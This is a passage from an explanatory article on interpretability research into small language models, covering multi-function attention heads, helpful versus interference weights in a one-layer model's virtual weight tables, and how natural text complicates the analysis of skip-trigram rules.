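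One head was already known for measuring the width of a line of text. From each line break, it attends to the previous one, which helps the model predict when to start a new line. On broad text, it also linked the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and three more digits. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for these three functions, so the functions seem to be distinct within the head.

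The attention patterns suggested that the rule for years covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Examples drawn from text had not revealed this limit.

An attention head can do several jobs without superposition, because it writes in many dimensions and can use different ones for each job. A neuron can write along only one direction, so if it has unrelated roles, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. The skip-trigram task already allowed for heads with several jobs, since one head can store many rules with different source tokens. The assumption that a head has one job came from how people interpreted heads, and the algebra of attention doesn't require it.

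Earlier work had found that a second head selects the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to find the part of the context that the model was about to mention again, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Answering multiple-choice questions was one case of this. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, though they haven't found a description precise enough to test on every example.

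A third head was only partly understandable. When a sentence listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly, the head attended from the country to the foreign city. It did this in 98% of 185 test sentences. In ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see, and many examples did not clearly fit it. The test sentences showed one thing the head does, but not how much of its behavior that accounts for.

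These cases are evidence against narrow tests on real models at least as much as against synthetic tasks. The multiple-choice questions and the lists of cities each covered only a small part of what the model handles, and the result matches Olah's experience with arithmetic.

### Helpful, harmful and idle weights

Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams by looking for large entries in their tables. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether large entries matter. They trained a one-layer model with four heads and a feed-forward layer on English text and code, then rewrote it as tables of direct effects between tokens, positions, internal features and logits. This expanded about 2.9 million parameters into 331 million entries, which they call virtual weights.

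The model correctly predicted the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". On the direct path, however, the largest entry for "IN" favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This is probably because the model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions to represent them, so it can't set every entry independently. Entries that serve no purpose but arise as a side effect of setting others are called interference weights. Anthropic's synthetic models avoided the problem by giving each token its own dimension.

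Turner and colleagues measured how helpful an entry is by removing it and recording the change in loss. Suppose the entry adds c to the logit of a token whose probability is p. Without the entry, the loss on that prediction changes by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c))) + c if the token is correct

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c))) if it is not

For c = 2 and p = 1%, removing the entry raises the loss by 1.99 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.009 nats when it isn't. The entry therefore lowers the average loss if the token is correct more than about 0.4% of the time. The entry from "IN" to "utions" never meets that condition, so it raises the average loss whenever it affects the output.

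The researchers estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen entries, using a billion tokens of text:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries that helped on average | 47.6% |
| Entries that did nothing | 12.7% |
| Entries that did harm on average | About 40% |
| Total help compared with total harm | About 13 to 1 |
| Share of entries that supplied 90% of the help | 2.4% |
| Share of entries that supplied 99% of the help | 13.6% |

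Many of the averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The model can tolerate so many harmful entries because each does little damage. In every type of table, the strongest helpful entries affected the output at least ten times as much as any harmful one.

Removing the 70% of entries with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing entries by size worked much worse, so a list of the largest skip-trigrams in a text-trained model may contain some that the model never uses. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, though, the largest entries were also among the most useful. Even after heavy pruning, tens of millions of entries remain for a model with one layer.

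Elhage and colleagues left open how much skip-trigram "bugs" worsen a model's predictions, and the study does not settle it. The OV entry from "keep" to "bay" improves predictions after "at" but worsens them after "in". A measure that averages over all texts combines both effects, so the entry can count as helpful even though it causes a bug.

### What makes text different

Words that occur together make it hard to assign credit to a single rule. Suppose "Israel" and "Jerusalem" appeared in exactly the same texts, and the model should add 4 to the logit of some related word. It could add all 4 through "Israel", all 4 through "Jerusalem", or 2 through each, with the same loss. Heads can replace one another in the same way. Elhage and colleagues warn that an entry for one head may be zero only because another head already produces the effect.

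The rules in a typical skip-trigram task are also about equally common and equally worth learning, whereas in text a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Luger and colleagues think that multiple-choice questions make up too little of the data for a whole head to specialize in them, which would explain why the answer-selecting head has a broader role. The benefits are concentrated in 2.4% of the entries, but Turner and colleagues did not measure how much of this comes from frequency.

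Random tokens allow only exact matches, but language models also match words by meaning or sound. One head in Haiku attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", an earlier rhyming word. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". The rhyming head's QK circuit compared sounds instead of tokens, but its OV circuit copied what the head attended to, just as in an ordinary induction head. Jermyn and colleagues found similar features for surnames and for syllables that start with "C" or "K". A prefix-matching score on random tokens does not detect any of these matches.

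Feed-forward layers make single rules harder to isolate. When Turner and colleagues split the "ACETYLCHOLINE" prediction into three parts, the direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the feed-forward layer to "ATION". The model predicted "E" because all three parts gave it a fairly high score, although none ranked it first.

Another feature in the same model responds to line breaks in code, but the direct weight from the line-break token is small. In code, attention raises the feature's activity on line breaks and other whitespace tokens alike. Strong negative weights then switch it off for the other whitespace tokens. A researcher who listed only the attention rules would conclude that the feature responds to all whitespace in code.

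In models with more layers, a head may attend to a position for reasons that have little to do with the token there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out foreign cities attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A table of skip-trigrams would list a link between "Ivory" and "a" that holds in this sentence but is no use as a general rule.

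### The case for small tasks

Much of what small models showed about copying has held up in larger ones. Elhage and colleagues identified copying from the weights of one- and two-layer models. The heads that Luger and colleagues describe in a far larger model also copy what they attend to, even when they find it by rhyme. The complications are mostly in what determines where a head attends. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain this with their transcoders, which take the original heads' attention patterns as given.

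Small models also allow measurements that would take too much compute in larger models. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of fewer than 8,000 of the 331 million entries in a one-layer model. They say neither of their measures scales well to the largest models, so researchers can use the small model to find out which measures that need less compute are reliable.

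Small tasks can also reveal mechanisms that tools for large models miss. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not see how tokens compete for attention. They say it is an open question how often heads use this competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Shlegeris's four-string example relies on this kind of rule, as do the absence rules that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.
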